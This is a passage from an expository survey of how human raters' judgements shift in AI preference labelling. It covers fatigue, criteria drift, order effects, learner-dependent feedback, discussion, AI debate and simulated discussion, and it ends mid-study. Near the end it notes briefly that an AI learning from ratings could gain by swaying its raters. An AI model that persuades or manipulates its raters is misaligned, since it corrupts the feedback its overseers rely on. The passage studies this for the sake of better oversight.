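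### Tired or distressed raters

Raters may also judge differently because they are tired, bored or upset. One of the two annotators in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. That annotator called 11.5% of the recent papers' sentences annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, while the other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The sets contained different sentences, so this is only suggestive, but averaging the two annotators' rates would hide most of the change. The researchers shuffled old, recent and AI-written papers together, so comparisons between the types of paper should remain fair even if annotators become stricter during the work and their overall rates change.

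A more worrying possibility is that poor working conditions push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained distress come to prefer replies that comfort and validate people immediately. Raters might carry distress over from other jobs, such as screening violent material, or develop it while comparing replies to people in crisis.

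The paper contains a hypothesis, an audit method and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and by its own account, direct evidence from preference labelling is limited. The pilot would measure comforting language in text from three versions of an open model. It could show whether the measures work, but not whether distressed raters caused the language.

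Such an effect would matter if it exists, because adding raters would not remove it and further training can magnify it. Suppose raters make a fifth of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting reply by 15 percentage points. The overall share choosing that reply then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting reply a reward advantage of about 0.12. If further training uses a penalty strength of 0.1 for straying from the starting model, the best policy's odds of producing the comforting reply would more than triple.

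Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. For estimating an average, they would be only about as informative as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

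To help test the idea, a developer could show raters the same pairs, called anchor items, at the start and end of a shift, and compare days of distressing work with ordinary days. Suppose 80% of fresh raters prefer the more practical reply in one pair and 30% do in another. If tired raters just pick the reply they like less by mistake 10% of the time, both shares move towards 50%, to 74% and 34%. If distressed raters have come to prefer comfort, both shares should fall.

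Existing retests provide little evidence about long shifts. Zhang and colleagues found that neither the time of day nor an idea's position in the survey explained the scores for the repeated idea, but their participants rated only seven ideas in one sitting. Someone who labels replies all day may become much less consistent.

### What a third rating adds

Asking people the same question twice can show how often they change their answers and whether more of them move one way than the other. To tell whether a change lasts, a researcher has to ask at least three times and look at the order of the answers. Someone who chooses patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five is 50% stable, and so is someone who alternates between them. The first pattern suggests a lasting change, while the second looks like indifference.

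As with the occasional slips in Converse's interviews, noise should leave about half of the raters who switch between the first and second ratings keeping their new answer on the third. This holds even if some raters are much steadier than others, because for any fixed probability $p$ of picking A, keeping the new answer and switching back are equally likely:

$$P(ABB) + P(BAA) = P(ABA) + P(BAB) = p(1-p)$$

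If clearly more than half keep the new answer, something has lasted.

Raters may repeat their previous answer because they remember it and want to be consistent, which would make their judgements look steadier than they are. A longer gap makes this less likely, but gives people more time to learn something relevant or change their tastes. Zhang's scientists could have read new papers or thought further about the idea during the weeks between surveys. So even when researchers provide no new information before a retest, they are partly assuming that the raters have learned nothing new.

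Even if a rater's new answer persists after they have forgotten giving it, the change could reflect a new taste or a better reason. Repeat ratings alone cannot separate the two, because the new answer would be expected to last in either case. They also do not show that an answer is right, since a rater who misses a flaw once may miss it every time.

To judge whether an argument or a fact has changed raters' minds, researchers need to know how often raters change their judgements without one. Imagine 100 raters who would all prefer A on reflection but pick the wrong reply 20% of the time. At first, 80 choose A and 20 choose B. Asked again with no argument, 16 of the 20 switch to A and 16 of the 80 switch to B, so the totals stay the same. But a researcher who presented a case for A only to the 20 who had chosen B would see 80% of them switch to A, even if none of them had listened. To measure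 the argument's effect, the researcher needs a comparison group of raters who also chose B and who judge the pair again after the same gap without hearing the argument.

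## How standards change as raters see more outputs

A rater who judges outputs all day may see hundreds of others before she sees the same one again. Those outputs may have taught her what a good answer needs, or they may have shifted her standard without giving her any reason to prefer the new standard. For example, a mediocre summary can look good after a run of poor ones. A developer would want to keep the changes that come from learning and correct for the other shifts.

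### Criteria that people find while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gave the name criteria drift to changes in people's standards that come from looking at the outputs they are judging. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers who have too many outputs to read and want automatic checks instead. EvalGen works as follows:

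1. A language model, GPT-4, reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit. The developer can edit or delete these and add others.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a language model acting as judge.
3. While it does so, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades and reports how well it matches.

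Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the main task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and others later wished they had.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria, and several participants went back to change earlier grades. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag, such as "#Nike", and sometimes wrote just "Nike". This participant then rethought what the rule about hashtags was for, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

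The hashtag case looks like learning, because the original rule did not specify what to do with "Nike". It is harder to defend the change made by two participants who began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Perhaps they realised that one stray item did little harm, or they got used to the model's mistakes. Suppose each item has an 80% chance of being a proper noun. About 51% of three-item outputs would pass the strict rule and 90% would pass the relaxed one, so the model would appear to have improved greatly even though it had not changed.

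A rater's grades can also stay consistent after their standard has changed. One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because people revise them in response to outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing the law. However, the study had nine people work for less than an hour, so it cannot show whether criteria ever settle. It also did not check whether the later criteria were better.

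The conclusion also covers two situations. People cannot list every failure in advance, but they may already have a view about one they have not listed. The participant might have given the same answer if someone had described the "Nike" output beforehand and asked whether it was acceptable. In that case, seeing the output only brought out a standard the participant already held. If the participant would have given a different answer or none, seeing the outputs helped create the standard.

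The idea is older than language-model evaluation. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) described how people's idea of a category, such as spam or travel-related web pages, changes as they label examples. They called this concept evolution and studied it in five experiments, one of them a controlled laboratory study. To address it, they proposed letting people organise examples into groups as they labelled. According to course slides from the University of Washington, grouping and tagging make people's decisions visible, and moving, merging or splitting groups helps people revise them.

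Someone labelling pages as travel or not travel might put several pages about suitcases in one group, then decide fifty pages later that shopping does not count as travel. She can move the whole group at once, whereas with ordinary labelling she would have to remember and find each page. Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently when they could group pages this way. Consistency prevents the early labels in a training dataset from following one rule and the later labels another, though it does not make the final category a good one.

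### Learning from outputs or overfitting to them

A criterion that someone writes after seeing a few outputs may fit only those outputs. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that criteria drift involves this problem.

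Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor took part in the study. Each participant read three requests in one field, such as a request for diet advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding more. Five language models did the same task.

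The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Mathematics teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting at first and an average of 1.8 afterwards. Dietitians' criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The second count includes only criteria they added or changed, so the ones they had already written could still stand, and the drop does not mean that they stopped caring about follow-up questions.

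Some of the new criteria drew on knowledge the experts already had. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other criteria required what the answer on the screen already did. After one answer opened with the statement that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. The language models wrote criteria of this kind most often. One of them added a criterion that the response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, which can't be used to judge help with other equations.

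Experts, lay people and language models wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers. This is weak evidence that they were converging on the right ones, because everyone in a field had read the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues point out that people who receive the same information tend to shift their beliefs in the same direction. The study also had no group that spent another fifteen minutes thinking without seeing any answers, so some of the added criteria may have come from the extra time.

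Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if there is money for it, return later to look for errors and omissions. This advice seems to contradict the finding that people cannot state their criteria in advance, but the two studies gave people very different tasks. Dietitians have professional standards to apply, such as a limit on added sugar, while few people have settled views on how to list the celebrities in a tweet. The recommendation is untested, since the researchers did not check whether either set of criteria led to more reliable scores.

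### Tools that build criteria from examples

Newer tools treat changing criteria as normal. *EvalAssist* (2025), by Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, describes a tool in which people write criteria, see how an AI evaluator applies them to a few outputs, and adjust. Fifteen practitioners carried out 131 evaluations across six tasks. They made their criteria more specific or more general, changed their own judgements, or switched to a different AI evaluator. Any of these changes could increase agreement between person and evaluator. A clearer criterion would be a real improvement, but someone who picks the evaluator that agrees with her has learned little about the outputs. The researchers recommend showing people a variety of tasks so that their criteria do not become too specific.

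*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Attune, which uses a language model to compare many records, such as student essays or simulated patient notes, with one another. Attune turns those comparisons into scores and derives criteria from the reasons the model gave. The user therefore starts with criteria that reflect the whole set, not just the first few items. One participant who scored essays welcomed this, because without a rubric drawn from the essays "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays".

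Eight domain experts each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. Most added or deleted a few criteria early on and rarely revisited them after the first inspection, though they kept adjusting how the criteria combined into scores. Standards may settle sooner when people begin with a view of the full range, or the participants may have accepted a plausible list and stopped looking. Each had checked only three to eight records against their own scores, and Chopra and colleagues warn that such lists can give a false sense of objectivity.

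Attune also discusses whether a standard *should* depend on the other items. Two participants thought it was often reasonable to fix the spread of scores in advance when grading on a curve or choosing applicants for a set number of places. Others objected to doing so in sensitive work such as medical triage. A rater should lower an essay's score after reading several better ones if the score is meant to show how the essay ranks within its class, but the quality of other answers is irrelevant when a score is meant to show whether a medical answer is safe.

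### The item just before

Other items can also affect a rater's scores in ways that have little to do with learning. One annotator scoring Estonian texts for subjectivity reported a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the next ones lower. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests that such effects may explain part of the disagreement between annotators, since each saw the texts in a different random order.

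Larger datasets provide stronger evidence than one person's impression, and they support the same conclusion. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw items. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for links between consecutive answers in three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence that a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next.

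A simple formula shows how such an effect works and how large it would have to be to matter:

$$s_t = q_t - \kappa\,(q_{t-1} - \bar q)$$

Here $s_t$ is the score a rater gives to the item in position $t$, $q_t$ is the score she would give it on its own, and $\bar q$ is the average of $q_t$ over all items. A positive $\kappa$ means contrast, so an item loses points when it follows a good one. A negative $\kappa$ means scores are pulled towards the previous item. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, an item that follows one 3 points above average loses 0.3 points. In a random order, consecutive scores would then have a correlation of about −0.1, which is the kind of pattern Mathur and colleagues looked for. If some raters show contrast and others the opposite, the correlation across all of them can be close to zero even though every rater is affected.

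Contrast would increase the variance of the scores by a fraction $\kappa^2$, which is only 1% when $\kappa$ is 0.1 and 9% when it is 0.3. Even 9% would account for only a modest part of the inconsistency that Zhang and colleagues found when scientists scored the same research idea twice.

Order matters more if all raters see the items in the same sequence. An item that follows an excellent one then loses points with every rater, and hiring more raters does not correct this. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, the gains and losses mostly cancel out when the scores are averaged.

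Comparisons offer further protection against shifting standards. If a run of excellent replies makes a rater stricter, she would score both replies in the next pair lower on a 7-point scale. But if both drop by the same amount, her choice between them stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons don't protect against earlier items changing how much she cares about a particular feature. After ten rambling replies she may be unusually keen on short ones, which would favour the shorter reply in the next pair.

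### Feedback that depends on the learner

Raters often judge a system that is improving, and people who teach tend to respond to improvement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward), with 0 for neither.

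The researchers had programmed the dog's movements in advance. In the first two rounds it crossed the green squares, took a needlessly long way round them, or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third round it took the long way round for every group. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same action in all groups.

| Dog's route in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
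|---|---|---|
| Across the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| The long way round | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Each worker saw only one version, so nobody revised a judgement, but as a dog improved, a single trainer could easily start punishing a step they had earlier rewarded.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

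$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the learner's current way of behaving. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total if it follows $\pi$ from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose a trainer is teaching an assistant to support its claims. She values a claim at 0 with no source, 5 with a vague source ("studies show"), and 10 with an exact citation. These values never change, and no answer affects later rewards. She gives feedback equal to the advantage.

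| Stage | No source / vague / exact | Average value | Feedback on a vague source | Feedback on an exact citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 |
| Middle | 30% / 40% / 30% | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 0% / 10% / 90% | 9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

The trainer praises the vague source at first and criticises it later, although she has wanted exact citations all along. She also praises exact citations less as they become routine. Her judgements change because "better than usual" means something different at each stage, so she is answering a different question, as InstructGPT's contractors were when their instructions changed. She has not made a mistake, changed her goal or learned anything new about sources.

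An algorithm that treats her feedback as a fixed score would record 4.5 for a vague source early on and 0.5 for an exact citation late in training, and might conclude that the vague source was better. MacGlashan and colleagues report a robot example in which TAMER, an earlier method that assumes feedback does not depend on the learner's behaviour, could unlearn a behaviour as the trainer's praise tapered off.

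Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the current policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, f$$

$\theta$ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and a score of zero leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ stops common actions from dominating just because they get more feedback.

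COACH doesn't need to know the trainer's baseline. If she subtracts the same amount $v$ from her feedback on every action, the average effect on the update is

$$-v\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = -v\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, her feedback still moves the policy towards the actions she values more.

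This is fortunate, because workers' feedback in the dog experiment does not closely match the advantage function. A dog that always takes the long way round is behaving as usual when it does so again, so the advantage is zero, but workers punished that step by 18.3 points on average. The advantage function also implies that they should have punished it more when the dog had previously taken the best route, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps workers compared the dog with what they expected after two rounds of training. COACH can handle that baseline too, as long as a trainer applies it equally to every action available to the learner at that moment.

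MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

For language models, this problem affects scores and thumbs-up ratings more than comparisons. In the citation example, the exact citation scores 5 points higher than the vague source at every stage, so a trainer comparing the two side by side would give the same answer throughout. A developer who wants to reuse old thumbs-up ratings needs to know how good the system was when people gave them. Reweighting the ratings by age alone isn't enough, because even a rating from last week can be out of date if the system has improved since.

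### Telling learning from displacement

**Re-rating early items.** A developer can ask raters to judge some of their first outputs again, with the earlier grades hidden so that they don't try to match them. Suppose a rater at first passed 80% of outputs, with or without hashtags, and has since adopted a rule against hashtags. If she now passes 20% of those with hashtags and 80% of the rest, she is applying the rule. If she passes 60% of both, she has become stricter for some other reason. Repeating the test after a day's break also helps, because the effect of the last few items should have faded, but a rule she believes in should remain.

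Shankar and colleagues also suggest regrading, which they compare to teachers updating a rubric and going back over earlier work. Regrading puts every item under the same standard, but it can't show that the standard is right. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns could have applied the relaxed rule perfectly to all 100 tweets, and the rule could still have been wrong.

An experiment could test whether the order in which raters see outputs changes their standards. Two groups would see the same forty outputs, one from worst to best and the other from best to worst, and then rate the same ten new ones. If raters learned only from the content of the forty outputs, both groups should rate the new ones alike. If the group that has just seen the best outputs rates them more harshly, the order has shifted its standard.

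For routine work, shuffling the items separately for each rater is simpler, but it can remove information that raters need. A sigh in a recorded conversation may be hard to interpret without the sentences before it. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compares emotion labels from people who heard clips in context with labels from people who heard them in random order. As an outside check, it also examines how closely each set of labels matched what the speakers reported feeling.

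To test whether raters' criteria overfit the outputs they have read, a developer could have groups of raters write criteria after reading outputs from different models, then ask new raters to apply each set to outputs from a model that none of the groups had seen. If the sets give similar scores, the groups have probably learned something about the task. If each set gives higher scores for the habits of the model its group read, the groups have overfitted. The developer should also test criteria that people wrote before seeing any outputs, to find out whether looking at outputs helped.

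High agreement is not enough, because the easiest criteria to agree on may be the least important. Raters will almost always agree on whether an answer uses bullet points, but a dietitian would have to check whether its diet advice is safe for someone with Crohn's disease.

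## What discussion and argument do to ratings

When two raters disagree about whether some diet advice is safe, a developer can ask them to discuss it. If one of them then switches, the matching labels don't show whether her judgement became more accurate or only closer to her colleague's.

In most studies of discussion, raters judge an item alone, exchange reasons, and then judge it again, ideally in private. If the group must give one joint answer instead, the researcher cannot tell who was convinced and who merely went along.

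### Questions with a right answer

Researchers began adding arguments to crowd work because voting fails when most workers make the same mistake. In *MicroTalk* (2016), Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues tested a workflow for such cases by giving a difficult language task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some workers had to justify their answers, and others could reconsider theirs after reading a counter-argument from someone who had answered differently. Individual workers' accuracy improved by 20%, and counting only workers who gave complex explanations improved it further.

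A ready-made counter-argument may not address the reason a particular worker went wrong. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) therefore had workers argue with each other in real time, over several turns. One task was relation extraction, which means identifying the relationship a sentence establishes between two things it names, such as a person having lived in a certain city. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the older kind of system. On a second task, based on the word-association game Codenames, the paper reports a rise from 66.7% to 98.8%. Replies aimed at a worker's own reasoning seem to help more than general ones, although a longer exchange also gives people more time to think.

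Chess puzzles allow a finer measure, because a chess program can rank all the possible answers. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recruited 107 online groups of two to five players. Each player chose one of five moves in each of three puzzles, discussed the puzzles by text chat, and then chose again individually. The best of the five moves scored 1, the second best 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

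The average score rose from 0.473 before discussion to 0.552 afterwards. Someone picking moves at random would average about 0.457, so by this measure the players had done barely better than chance on their own.

Many discussions lowered the group's score, however. Across 321 puzzle discussions, the average score rose in 157, fell in 114 and stayed the same in 50. In 52 discussions, the group's most common final answer was the best move, which only a minority had chosen at first. In another 11, it was a best move that nobody had chosen at first. But in 60 discussions, at least one player started with the best move and the group settled on something else. These losses were slightly more common than the minority's 52 successes but smaller, averaging 0.17 points compared with a gain of 0.41.

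When a player disagreed at first with the most active speaker, the odds of switching to that speaker's answer were 3.8 times as high if that answer was the best move than if it wasn't. Players were also more likely to switch if the speaker gave more reasons, but the speaker's share of the talking made no clear difference.

This is encouraging, but the study has no comparison group that looked at the puzzles again without discussing them. Some of the improvement, and some of the apparent shift toward good answers, may have come from looking a second time.

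### Why higher agreement proves little

Suppose three raters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two replies, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 52% of the time. If they then talk and whoever is outnumbered gives way, agreement rises to 100% and each rater's accuracy rises to 64.8%. A majority vote on their first answers would have given the same accuracy without any discussion.

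Now suppose the worse reply is misleading, so each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. Agreement still rises from 52% to 100% when the outnumbered rater gives way, but accuracy falls from 40% to 35.2%. A developer who looked only at agreement would see the same improvement in both cases.

To be useful, a discussion has to beat a vote on the raters' first answers, not just the accuracy of the average rater. MicroTalk beat methods that only combine answers. In the chess groups, agreement and accuracy were only loosely connected. Among the discussions after which a larger share of players chose the same move, average scores rose in 143 and fell in 102.

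People can also move towards a group's answer without hearing any reasons for it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, each participant compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. They conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, so many of those who conformed in public had probably not changed their minds.

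A private second rating doesn't fully remove the problem, because other people's answers can influence what someone believes. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had people estimate the answers to factual questions several times. Between rounds, some participants saw others' estimates, while a control group did not. Seeing the estimates made people's answers more alike and made people more confident, but the group's collective answer became no more accurate. Participants had exchanged numbers but no arguments, so raters may also converge just from seeing one another's scores before they discuss an item.

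Dataset builders nevertheless often report agreement after discussion as a sign of quality. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge long research reports written by AI. Three annotators, who each had a PhD or were studying for one, independently ranked the reports for each task. If their rankings differed, they discussed them and tried to reach a consensus. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion.

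Discussion may well have corrected mistakes, since it is easy to miss something in a long technical report. But the annotators were trying to agree, so the higher figure mainly shows that they often succeeded. A more informative test would have new annotators rank the same reports without hearing the discussion. If their rankings matched the consensus more often than they matched a vote on the first rankings, the original annotators had probably noticed something during discussion that other readers could see too.

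Liu and colleagues also discarded the cases that remained unresolved, because each report might have had its own strengths, with no clear winner. The remaining labels are cleaner as a result, but the benchmark cannot show how a reward model handles choices on which careful experts disagree.

Agreement rises even more easily when raters can see an answer key. Zhu and colleagues trained twelve annotators to label the messages in the chess chats. For each message, the annotators recorded its role in the discussion, whether it expressed a tentative or a firm opinion, and whether a similar remark would be useful from an AI facilitator. Their labels matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after they had seen the reference and revised their answers. The researchers warn against reading the second figure as independent agreement, since it measures how annotators responded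 to the reference.

They also had 12 of the finished chats labelled again independently, which gives a rough idea of how much of the training's effect lasted. The table shows agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1.

| Label | Training, before seeing the reference | Training, after seeing it | Later independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message did | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Tentative or firm | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
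| Useful from an AI facilitator | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The last column comes from different chats and compares new labels with the dataset's own, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The differences still make sense, because annotators could recognise a tentative message by phrases such as "maybe" or "I think", and that simple rule also works on new messages. Judging whether a remark would be useful is harder, and some of the agreement during training probably came from copying the reference.

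Discussion also affects how much evidence a set of labels provides. Three matching labels from raters who have talked to one another may reflect one person's opinion, but training a reward model on them would treat them as three independent judgements. A developer who keeps the ratings from before the discussion as well as the later ones can still see how much independent support each label had.

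### Disagreements that discussion may not settle

Raters may disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier work on crowd discussion mostly assumed that every disagreement could be resolved. They studied one classification task with objective answers and one that was more subjective, and found that discussion could improve accuracy. Whether a group settled a case depended on how much and why its members had disagreed at first, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

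Disagreements with different causes need different remedies. Suppose raters are judging whether the comment "Look it up yourself" is rude. Some may be unsure because they can't see the message it replied to, and discussion won't supply that message. Others may have seen the whole exchange but disagree about how blunt a stranger may be, so they would have to discuss that standard.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to separate these cases by asking raters for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one. A wide range means that the rater finds the item ambiguous. Raters disagree when their ranges overlap less than ranges of that width would by chance. For two raters on a scale from 0 to 1, the measure is

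$$\text{disagreement} = w' - \text{overlap}$$

Here the overlap is the share of one rater's range that the other's range covers. The width of the other's range, $w'$, is roughly the overlap expected if that range's position were random. Suppose one rater gives 0.2–0.6 and another gives 0.4–0.8. Each range covers half of the other, so disagreement is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Both raters are rather unsure, but their ratings are compatible. If they instead give 0.1–0.3 and 0.6–0.8, each is more certain, but their ranges do not overlap, so disagreement is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

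The researchers tested two remedies on 50 pairs of words, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. The first remedy was added context, such as the message a comment replied to. For the second, separate workers discussed their disagreements in groups of two or three and wrote guidelines for future raters. New raters then judged the items with the context, the guidelines or neither.

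| Remedy | Items | Measure | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The most ambiguous 10% | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | The 10% with most disagreement | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |

A tenth of each set is only five items, and the researchers picked them because they scored highest in the first round, so some of the scores would have fallen anyway when new raters judged the items. But the remedy that did not match the problem produced no significant reduction, which suggests that chance does not fully explain the drop.

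The guidelines had no significant effect on either measure when applied to all the items, though the averages rose slightly. One guideline for word pairs was to count antonyms, such as "light" and "dark", as similar, which settles a few pairs but doesn't help with most others. On the word pairs with the most disagreement, the guidelines also made individual raters less certain, perhaps by giving them more to consider.

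Discussion made people's ratings more alike here without anyone giving way in person, since the new raters never met the people who wrote the guidelines. Chen and Zhang did not measure whether anyone became more accurate. For the rule about antonyms, it is hard to say what accuracy would mean. "Light" and "dark" concern the same subject but have opposite meanings, so both sides had a reasonable case before the guideline made the question more precise.

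On questions of value, a developer has no answer key for checking a revised judgement. Two people could each bring their judgements and principles into harmony, as Rawls described, and still disagree about the comment. But the developer can check some of how a rater reached her new judgement. If she changed her mind because someone told her that the comment quoted a film, the developer can look up whether it did. The developer can also ask her again in private a few days later, when she has no colleague to please.

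Comparing separate groups also helps show why raters came to agree. Suppose ten groups discuss the same comment and each reaches complete agreement, but five call it rude and five call it acceptable. The members have converged within each group without finding a reason that persuades people generally. If all ten groups start with mixed views and reach the same verdict, they are more likely to have found a common reason, although they might also share a prejudice. Where groups remain divided, the developer can keep both labels instead of pressing the raters for a consensus.

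### Arguments made by an AI

Raters may need help with outputs that are too long or technical to check alone, and an AI could help by giving them arguments to consider. Whether this makes ratings more accurate depends on how readily raters move towards false conclusions as well as true ones.

To see why, suppose an AI argues for one of two answers, chosen by a coin toss, and that an argument for the answer a rater already favours has no effect. Let $a$ be the share of raters who are right at first. Let $t$ be the chance that a mistaken rater switches after hearing a case for the right answer, and $f$ the chance that a correct rater switches after hearing a case for the wrong one. Accuracy then changes by

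$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-a)\,t - a f\big]$$

Suppose 70% of raters start with the right answer. If discussion moves 30% of them to the wrong answer and 30% of the other raters to the right one, accuracy falls by 12 points to 58%, because more raters have a correct answer to lose. To keep accuracy at 70%, raters who start out wrong would have to be about 2.3 times as likely to switch as those who start out right.

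The results would look very different if the AI always defended the right answer. The same raters would improve from 70% to 79%, even though they can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Researchers therefore need to include arguments for wrong answers, as well as the usual comparison group that judges the item again without any argument.

One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each adviser is meant to expose the other's errors. In one early test, people who had read a long text wrote convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Readers who had not seen the whole text judged no more accurately with these arguments than without them, although short extracts from the text did help.

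Later experiments allowed more exchange. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

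The debaters in these experiments could quote from the story, and the judges could rely on the quotations, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the relevant passages, as the earlier result with extracts suggests. The judges also had little to revise, because they hadn't read the story and had no settled view of it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of a rater who already has an opinion. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease with help from AI advisers. They were more accurate after hearing two opposed advisers than after one, but the sceptics benefited less.

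These results support showing raters arguments for both sides, at least when the advisers are about equally able and the raters can check some of the evidence. They don't show that debate would help a rater choose between two jokes, where neither adviser has a passage to quote.

Hearing only one side may be riskier now that AI systems can argue so well. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is neither correct nor incorrect, so the donation result shows how strongly AI can persuade people, but not whether it can persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of a truth. Still, a developer cannot assume that a rater changed her mind for a good reason just because an AI gave her a reason,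 particularly if the AI learns from her ratings and can gain by influencing them.

### Replacing the discussion with a simulation

Discussion is expensive, so a developer might hope to have language models do it instead of raters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records from a project on mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had independently labelled what tutors were doing in each message, such as giving a hint or praising the student. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label.

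The experts initially disagreed on 336 messages. For each message, the researchers gave two copies of the language model GPT-4o one expert's original label each and had them debate for up to ten rounds. The models' decision matched what the experts eventually agreed on in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when each model also received a profile drawn from its expert's doctoral thesis.

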